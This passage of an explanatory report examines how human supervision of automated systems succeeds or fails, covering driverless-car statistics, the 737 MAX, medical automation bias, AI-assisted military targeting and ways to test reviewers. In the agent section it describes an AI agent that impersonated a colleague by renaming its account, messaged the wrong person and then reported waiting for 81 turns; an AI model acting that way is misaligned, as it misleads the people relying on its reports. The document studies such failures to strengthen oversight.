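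Independent researchers also found fewer crashes, but the difference was smaller. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to judge which of the companies' reports met that standard, and kept only 22 per cent of 736 crashes. In San Francisco the reduction was 35 per cent, whereas Waymo's own figure for injury crashes there is 90 per cent. The two results cover different periods and types of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much the reduction depends on the choice of measure.

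IIHS could not calculate rates for other driverless companies because they do not publish their mileage. Level 3 cars are very rare, so the evidence on requested takeovers comes mainly from experiments.

The apparent benefit of supervised driving depends heavily on the comparison group. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD engaged (The Next Web, 2026). The other rates in the table are also Tesla's, taken from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

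| Comparison group | Miles per major collision | FSD's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All US drivers | 660,000 | 8.0 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking, which most older cars lack. The safety engineer Philip Koopman therefore objects to the first comparison, noting in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average US car is more than 12 years old. He also argues that none of Tesla's headline claims stands up to scrutiny.

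Even the last row is not a like-for-like comparison. In 2025, 63 per cent of FSD miles in Tesla's North American data were on highways, compared with 46 per cent of manual miles in cars with active safety features. On the same type of road, Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD. But the company does not control for weather, traffic or time of day, and acknowledges that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions.

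The FSD collision rate measures the software and the driver together. If drivers were preventing nine out of ten collisions the software would otherwise cause, the software alone would have one collision every 530,000 miles, which is worse than the US average. A good supervised record is therefore weak evidence that the software would be safe without a driver watching.

Reports of individual crashes have the opposite weakness, since they seldom include mileage. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports nearly 50 special federal investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe further cases from partly redacted federal records. Such records can show that a system was on, but not whether it caused the crash or how many crashes it prevented.

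*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes in which airbags deployed while Tesla driver assistance was in use in the first nine months of 2026. It argues that crashes are growing faster than miles driven. City driving makes up a growing share of those miles, and city roads are harder to drive on, which could partly explain the trend.

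### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when safety assessors assume that pilots will take over successfully. The aircraft had a flight-control function called MCAS, which used fixed rules and no machine learning. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it. The lower rating required less protection against faults, and MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing's assumption that pilots would intervene therefore helped to justify a design that made them more likely to have to. Car engineers run the same risk when they rate a fault as easy to control because they expect the driver to correct it.

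The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react in about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator under easier conditions than those of a real failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that these tests triggered the MCAS movement without the sensor fault that would cause it. In real flight, the fault also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots had to make sense of these confusing symptoms while the aircraft repeatedly pitched down.

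A false sensor reading activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. The Lion Air crew kept pulling the nose up but did not identify the cause. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and switched off the motor it used, but struggled to move the stabiliser by hand at high speed. Of the four steps, the first takeover failed at understanding and the second at acting.

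The same Lion Air aircraft had developed the fault on its previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor and landed safely. It would therefore also have been wrong to assume that crews would never correct the fault, but Boeing's rating was valid only if they did so almost every time.

### Approving a software agent's steps

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages. A person may approve each action or only supervise the agent as it works.

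Approving each step can catch an action that is plainly wrong on its own, such as deleting a customer database, but it is much less useful against a mistaken belief that makes later actions look reasonable. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

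Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. A person approving all 98 would have had two useful chances to intervene, among dozens of requests to let the agent keep waiting. The message might have looked harmless to anyone who did not check the recipient.

Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by AI agents. The first error typically appeared 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the task failed, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. A person who saw the whole record might have done better, but a prompt that shows only the next action would hide most of that evidence. An AI model labelled the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so the percentages do not measure how often agents go wrong or how many errors a human supervisor would catch.

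Many users stop approving steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have learned when to step in, or interrupting may have been the only control they had left. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, but an agent will not stop for an error it has failed to recognise.

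### When a supervisor reduces risk

Bainbridge thought supervision could still be useful, since an operator can shut down a process safely if it can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge would not build the plant. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, so that the operator notices.

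A chiller plant can meet these conditions. If a learned controller turns off too much cooling, the building may take an hour or two to become uncomfortable, and the rising temperature reveals the problem. An operator who needs 20 minutes to respond can still hand control back to the old rules. That operator could not respond in time to a fault that damaged a compressor in two seconds.

Drivers also prevent some harm in less favourable conditions. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the cases in which the car was still closing in were resolved within five seconds of disengagement. They also found that drivers were more likely to take over when the car approached the vehicle ahead faster than their model of a human driver would. This suggests drivers notice at least some of the system's visible mistakes, though the data do not show what would have happened without them.

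A supervisor can also respond to situations the designers did not foresee. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers too often treat variation in human behaviour as a liability, when it also lets people adapt. The third pilot on the earlier Lion Air flight, for example, was not part of any safeguard in the aircraft's design.

Software agents are often easier to stop safely than cars. A coding agent that works on a separate copy of the files can pause at any time without harming users, and a person can inspect the complete change before it goes live. An agent that makes payments as it works is harder to supervise, because stopping it does not recover the money. Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that restoring such an agent to an earlier state can cause it to repeat a payment.

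## How decision support fails through its user

An advisory tool relies on a person to act on its output, so its errors cause harm only through that person's decisions. The person can also cause harm when the tool is right. The table traces five such failures from what appears on the screen to the effect on the patient.

| Failure | On the screen | What the user does | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | A 3 per cent melanoma score for a cancerous mole | Sends the patient home | The cancer spreads before anyone looks again |
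| Rejecting right advice | The correct diagnosis of a rare disease | Keeps to a more familiar diagnosis | The patient gets the wrong treatment |
| Ignoring frequent alerts | The tenth sepsis warning of the shift, and the first real one | Closes it unread | Antibiotics start hours late |
| Using a tool outside its purpose | A normal-looking score that measures something else | Treats the score as valid | The patient misses care they need |
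| Losing the skill to check | No mark beside a growth in the bowel | Fails to notice the growth unaided | The growth turns into cancer |

In the event tree, accepting wrong advice lowers the correction rate d. Rejecting correct advice and ignoring real alerts raise the wrongful override rate w. Using a tool outside its purpose raises the model's error rate. As users lose skill, d falls gradually, so a value measured when a hospital installs the tool may be too high a year later.

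### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the best-known measurement of automation bias. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

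| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The second column gives d for these planted errors, and the first implies that w was about 20 per cent. If 30 per cent of suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced readers would misrate about 38 per cent of the images and the very experienced about 29 per cent, while copying every suggestion would misrate 30 per cent. The gap between the columns does not measure the damage from wrong advice, because right advice may have raised the figures in the first column and the comparison does not include reading without suggestions.

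In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that tools in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and that the experiment's readings had no consequences for anyone. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists at every level of experience can be misled by wrong suggestions, but not how often this would happen at work. The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, and in a clinic that mistake leads to unnecessary tests more often than to a missed cancer.

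In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable without the mark but only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

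A missing mark can also mislead the user. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. Their median sensitivity on cancers that the AI missed was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. An assessor who estimated d from unaided readers would have put it at nearly twice its real value. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

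Readers may also withdraw a correct suspicion. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, two readers each gave a verdict, saw the AI's information and could then change their verdict. The first reader changed 66 verdicts from positive to negative and two from negative to positive, and the second changed 102 and four. Among images in the uncertain middle category, 25 of the first reader's 64 changes to negative and 29 of the second reader's 97 were for women who had cancer. The share of such mistakes should be much lower in ordinary screening, because few of the women have cancer. Most of each reader's changes were correct, so the AI also removed many false alarms.

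#### Advice from language models

Language models produce a similar effect in diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

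| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors did not affect scores on those cases, the reasoning score fell by about twice the average on the other three. The training did not fully protect the doctors from the errors, but because every participant had taken it, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

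Users sometimes agree with a wrong tool by coincidence. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested this with 13 family doctors and 260 simulated consultations. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and generated suggestions, but the doctors saw them in only about half. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error 55.8 per cent of the time if the suggestions were visible and 38.8 per cent of the time if they were hidden. The 17-point difference could be due to chance.

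This affects how researchers count automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainees in breast imaging, classifies a response as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. By that definition, the doctors who never saw the suggestions would have shown automation bias in 38.8 per cent of cases. Matching errors still do harm, because a reviewer who would have made the same mistake unaided cannot correct the AI's. But hiding the suggestion would not prevent these errors.

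Experience does not reliably protect people either. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, found that readers were wrong 72 per cent of the time after a wrong suggestion, and that experience made no significant difference. The bias may not be specific to advice from machines. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

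### Rejecting right advice

A doctor who rejects a tool's correct suggestion may do as much harm as one who accepts a wrong suggestion, but the mistake is harder to find afterwards. The patient's record shows the doctor's diagnosis and may not show that the tool suggested the right one.

Sánchez reviews a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues that suggests a large loss of this kind. Fifty doctors, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with access and 74 per cent for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

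The trial did not measure why, but Goh and colleagues proposed two explanations. Some doctors may have dismissed a correct answer because it contradicted their first impression. Others may have asked the model poor questions and never received the correct answer.

Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) counted rejections directly in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. German medical students received 73 correct suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and they rejected eight of these and gave a wrong diagnosis instead. That puts w at 11 per cent, well above the 2 per cent in the earlier worked example. The figure comes from students working on only three written cases, so it is a poor guide to the rate among practising doctors.

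### Ignoring frequent alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to warnings after too many false ones. It differs from rejecting advice because the user may never consider the case.

The conditions for this kind of failure arose with the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Hundreds of US hospitals deployed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that in a later evaluation on 38,455 hospital stays, the model detected 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

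Most of the false alerts occur because sepsis is rare. The published figures imply that about 66 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them, along with 17 per cent of the other 934 patients, or about 159 people. Even if a model detected all 66 but still flagged those 159, about seven in ten of its alerts would be false.

If checking one alert takes five minutes, staff spend about 41 minutes on alerts for every real case they find. A nurse who closes every alert unread would be right about seven times in eight, so staff learn from experience to ignore alerts. If they eventually respond to only half of the alerts, real or not, the tool helps with 11 of the 66 cases.

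The evaluation measured the model's performance, not how staff responded to its alerts, so it is evidence of the cause of alert fatigue, not its effects. Staff might not have noticed the poor performance because they see alerts one patient at a time, and nothing on the screen shows the two-thirds of sepsis cases that the model missed.

### Using a tool outside its purpose

A tool usually displays its output in the same format whether or not the tool suits the case. A skin-cancer model trained only on adults may give a child's mole a score of 3 per cent, and the clinician cannot tell from the number that the training data included no children. The clinician may then treat the score as valid and use it as a reason not to investigate.

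The mismatch can also be between what a score measures and what its users take it to measure. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the health systems treated that as a measure of how ill the patient was. Less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients scores that were too low for their needs.

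The audit covered 49,618 patients at one hospital. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a version that scored patients by how ill they were, the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The algorithm predicted cost well, so testing how accurately it did so would not have revealed the problem. Its users were not ignoring the instructions. The developers had chosen cost as the target, and staff who saw only the score could not know that cost was the wrong target for their decision.

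A tool may also lack information that a case requires. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, tested AMIE, a medical system built on Google's Gemini model. AMIE received the text reports of heart tests but not the dates of the scans. In one case, it treated two measurements of heart function as contradictory and inferred that one must be wrong. A cardiologist found from the patient's chart that both were correct and that they differed because the patient had been treated between the tests. A user without the chart, or without time to read it, might have repeated a test or discounted a correct result.

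### Losing the skill to check

A person can catch a tool's error only if they can still do enough of the task themselves. Bainbridge predicted that operators who only monitor a process would lose this ability, and there is now some evidence of the same problem in medicine.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Software that highlights suspicious areas on the video raises this rate. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the rate was 54.8 per cent with the software and 40.4 per cent without.

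Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had been using such software performed without it. In 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4 per cent in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

As Sánchez notes, the doctors were not randomly assigned, and the patients or the season could explain part of the difference. The centres may also have started using the software for some kinds of patients and not others. The study does not show whether the fall lasts or would occur in other specialties, but it does suggest the effect can appear within months.

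The harm depends on how often doctors work without the software. As a rough illustration combining the two studies, if the software raises the detection rate by 14.4 points when it is on, and relying on it lowers the rate by six points when it is off, a clinic would find more adenomas overall by using it in at least 29 per cent of examinations. Even a clinic that always used the software would depend on it more, since its doctors might no longer notice the growths it missed.

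Trainees, by contrast, may never learn the skill in the first place, which Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) call "never-skilling" in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In their example, a student who asks a language model to list the possible causes of sudden breathlessness does not practise telling heart problems from lung problems. A before-and-after comparison like the Polish one would not detect this, because the student has no earlier, better performance to compare with. Their account of how this could happen is plausible, but there is still little evidence that it does.

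### What 106 experiments found

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is the broadest test of whether people and AI do better together. It pools 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination scored a little under a quarter of a standard deviation lower than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content.

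In this comparison, an assisted doctor who makes fewer mistakes than an unassisted one still counts as a loss if the AI alone would have made even fewer. The negative average is therefore a reason not to assume that a human reviewer improves on a good model, but it is not evidence that people should stop using such tools.

Combining people with the AI improved results when people alone were better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people tend to give their own judgement extra weight. Suppose a person and a tool disagree on 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. The person switches to the tool's answer in 40 per cent of the cases where the tool is right and 20 per cent of those where it is wrong.

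| Who is stronger | Stronger party alone | Person keeps a right answer | Person adopts the tool's right answer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, right in 60 cases | 60 | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Tool, right in 60 cases | 60 | 32 | 24 | 56 |

The person behaves the same way in both rows, but favouring their own answer helps only if they are right more often than the system. A person who knows the task well is probably also better at recognising which answer is right, and this would widen the difference between the rows.

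The experiments end in June 2023, so the average is a poor guide to today's models. It is more worrying that people working with AI tended to do worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed people, because AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks.

The design of the experiments may also have contributed to the poor result. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Participants typically had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

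Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. The effect was a gain with feedback (g = 0.12) and a loss without it (g = −0.17), but neither was clearly different from zero. The loss was clearer (g = −0.31) when people received explanations of the AI's output but no feedback. None of the papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. Feedback is also slow in much of medicine, where a radiologist who dismisses a cancer may not learn of it for a year or more.

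### Trials in which assistance helped

The largest trial in Sánchez's review is MASAI, in which about 106,000 Swedish women had either AI-supported breast screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The trial is much stronger evidence than any of the experiments with planted errors, though it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

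O'Sullivan and colleagues also found a benefit. In their trial, nine general cardiologists assessed 107 past patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with AMIE's help, and specialists rated the assessments without knowing which were assisted. The specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1 per cent of the assisted assessments and 24.3 per cent of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8 and 37.4 per cent, respectively.

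The general cardiologists reported that AMIE had probably invented something clinically significant in 6.5 per cent of cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues say that cardiologists mostly identify such inventions, but the trial cannot show this, because the cardiologists could report only those they noticed. Any unnoticed invention would have gone into the final assessment, perhaps as one of the remaining errors. The trial shows that AMIE improved the cardiologists' work, but the specialists' comparison did not include AMIE's own assessments, so the trial does not show whether cardiologists using AMIE did better than AMIE alone.

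Roemer and colleagues randomised 68 medical students to diagnose three written rheumatology cases with or without ChatGPT-4o. Students without the model were right 32.4 per cent of the time, the model alone 71.6 per cent, and students with the model 77.5 per cent.

The event tree explains the gain. The model got 29 of 102 answers wrong. The published figures imply that the students got about 14 of those right but added the eight errors mentioned earlier by rejecting correct suggestions, so the number of errors fell from 29 to 23.

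All but one of the model's 29 errors came from a single case, that of a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The model usually suggested juvenile arthritis, a diagnosis for people who fall ill as children. Most students already knew the right answer. The first case was a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. The model almost always got it right, but none of the unassisted students recognised it. The students and the model did well on different cases, which is the negative covariance described earlier.

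Even so, the model's suggestion did harm in the arthritis case, where 73.5 per cent of the students in the assisted group were right before seeing it and only 52.9 per cent were right afterwards. A trial with three such cases could have found that assistance made students less accurate. Two students kept the correct diagnosis after asking the model about the age limit for juvenile arthritis.

Several conditions differ between the trials that found a gain and those that did not:

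- The cardiologists could look at the original scans, while AMIE had only text reports, so they had an independent way to check it.
- Roemer and colleagues gave the students a standard prompt and made them enter the whole case. This removed the problem of poor questions that may have held back the doctors in Goh's trial.
- The students recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the model's.
- They also started from a much lower level than the doctors, which left more room for improvement.
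- Dratsch and Qazi planted errors in 30 and 50 per cent of the test cases, whereas the cardiologists and students faced the errors that the models really made.

None of these trials varied one condition while holding the others constant, so they cannot show which condition matters most. The first condition has some support from other research, cited by Liu and colleagues, in which people deferred to AI more often when its output was harder to check. A radiologist can recheck a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis may take as much work as making one.

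### When volume rises

People in these experiments had a limited number of cases, but AI can also increase the number of decisions people have to check. The US military's use of AI to select targets in the 2026 war on Iran is an extreme example. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into one picture. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system also identified which unit could best strike a target and proposed how to do it.

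US and Israeli forces began the war with Iran on 28 February. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, describes that figure as reported and gives a total of more than 13,000 within 38 days. The US commander said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

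A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds for the whole operation, not the time anyone spent reviewing a target. A hundred people working in parallel around the clock would have had 144 minutes per target. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) explains that the military selects fixed targets in advance, sometimes years before a strike, and that reviewers normally recheck them in the last day or two.

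Proposing more targets can do more harm even if the tool stays equally accurate, because there are more errors to catch and reviewers have less time to check each target. Suppose that 50 reviewers each work 12 hours a day and that 1 per cent of proposed targets are wrong. With 100 targets a day, they have six hours for each. If they catch 90 per cent of the errors, one wrong strike gets through every ten days. With 1,000 targets a day, they have 36 minutes for each. If they then catch only 60 per cent of the errors, four wrong strikes get through every day, a fortyfold increase from a tenfold rise in targets.

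These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real correction rates. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets and that mistakes will follow.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a strike on Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab killed 156 people, including 120 children, according to O'Connor. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT, a US broadcaster. Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, witnesses and other evidence, and states that at least one US missile hit the school. In July the US government had still not directly accepted blame, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

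Information about the cause therefore comes mainly from unnamed officials. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that investigators had preliminarily found the US responsible and that the targeting data were out of date. Three sources told CNN that the targeting software had repeatedly warned staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is correct, the tool's alerts were right and people overrode them. The military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to the technology website The Decoder.

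The role of AI in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision, but this was his opinion and not an account of the investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the unreleased review. The headline goes further than the summary, which lists over-reliance on AI as one contributing factor alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

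Albergotti's sources, also unnamed, blame people instead. They say the site was probably on a list analysts had compiled over decades, and that the analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in the satellite images. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new images or by searching public records. Albergotti wrote in March, six months before Bloomberg's report.

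Sources also disagree about whether the strike was an accident. KEYT's report describes it as accidental. In *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2026) writes that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself, rather than hitting it while attacking the military site next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because US forces could have aimed at the building while believing, from old data, that it was still a military site.

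Most of these accounts mention out-of-date information, whether they blame the software or the analysts. A reviewer who checks a proposed target against the same old database is likely to approve it, however much time they have. Albergotti notes that even a list of Iranian businesses included the school, so other evidence was available. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can produce the same error faster.

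## Designing human review that catches errors

Human review counts as a safeguard only if the reviewer has evidence that does not come from the model, the competence to judge it, enough time, and the authority to refuse without penalty. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

### Testing the five conditions

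| Condition | How review fails without it | How an assessor can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | A doctor checks the model's advice against the model's own summary | Put an error in the model's input and see whether reviewers find it from another source |
| Competence | The reviewer cannot recognise a wrong answer | Test reviewers on cases with known answers, without the model |
| Time | The queue grows, and reviewers skim | Compare the time available per case with the time reviewers take to find planted errors |
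| Authority to refuse | The reviewer objects, but the action goes ahead | Run a drill in which a reviewer refuses, and time how long the action takes to stop |
| No penalty for refusing | Refusing costs the reviewer effort or standing | Compare the paperwork, targets and appraisals of people who refuse often and people who rarely do |

If harm develops faster than anyone can respond, the time condition fails and only automatic safeguards can help.

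Organisations often unintentionally penalise reviewers who reject AI output. Gaube and colleagues give the example of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly. A review form can have the same effect if it requires a justification only for rejections, because a reviewer with 80 cases left then has a reason to approve. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that people who make high-stakes decisions with AI justify them in their own words. This makes careless approval harder, but only if approvals need a justification too.

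Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their assessment template to a hiring system with two overseers, they found a risk that neither person would take responsibility because it was shared between them.

### Planted errors and real overrides

An assessor can measure the correction rate by planting known errors among cases that someone has already verified. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend counting false alarms too, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. They combine the two counts in a standard index of sensitivity:

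sensitivity = z(share of errors rejected) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose Ann rejects 90 per cent of planted errors but also half of the correct outputs, while Ben rejects 75 per cent of the errors and 5 per cent of the correct outputs. Ann's sensitivity is 1.3 and Ben's is 2.3. Ben catches fewer errors but is much better at telling errors from correct outputs. If Ben became strict enough to reject half of the correct outputs, he would catch about 99 per cent of the errors.

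Testing people with and without the model can also show whether they defer to it. If a person and a model have independent evidence, the square of their combined sensitivity (d′) should equal the sum of the squares of their individual sensitivities. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a person working alone catches 50 per cent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Their figures imply that, at the same rate, the model alone would catch about 80 per cent and the two together should catch 91 per cent. If the team catches only 80 per cent at that rate, the person adds nothing, either because they defer to the model or because both rely on the same evidence.

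Such tests need many cases. Even with 100 errors and 100 correct outputs, the result for the person working alone would be consistent with a catch rate of anywhere from about 31 to 69 per cent. Someone also has to remove the planted errors before they take effect.

Assessors can check human review more cheaply by using records of real work. If a model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and a reviewer changes one output in 1,000, the reviewer corrects at most 2 per cent of the errors. Frequent changes alone do not show that review is working, because a reviewer may introduce almost as many errors as they fix. To judge whether overrides improve decisions, the assessor needs an expert to decide a sample of overridden and approved cases without knowing what the reviewer did.

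The escalation rate, the share of cases that reviewers pass to someone more senior, is just as ambiguous. A rate near zero may mean that the cases are easy, or that reviewers have stopped escalating because nobody responds.

Assessors also need to repeat these tests, because reviewers' skills can fade. Gan and Gan simulate an organisation that pays for staff practice only when it seems worthwhile. With a more accurate automated checker, staff and checker together catch 99 per cent of errors instead of 87 per cent, so the organisation stops paying for practice. When that checker first fails, staff catch only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent for staff who had worked with the less accurate checker.

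These are simulated results, but US nuclear regulators already guard against this kind of decline. A reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for reviewers, with a minimum amount of unaided checking and regular tests without the model.

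### What the reviewer sees first

Review also depends on when the reviewer sees the model's answer.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer first | It is quick and can suggest something the reviewer would have missed | The reviewer may look only for evidence that fits the answer |
| The reviewer's answer first | The model cannot influence the reviewer's initial judgement | The reviewer may defend that judgement against a correct suggestion |
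| Two independent answers, then a comparison | Disagreements show which cases need a closer look | It takes a full second assessment and misses errors that both make |

Showing reviewers the model's answer first is a well-documented source of error. Even very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But reviewers who answer first may benefit less from the model's correct suggestions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards.

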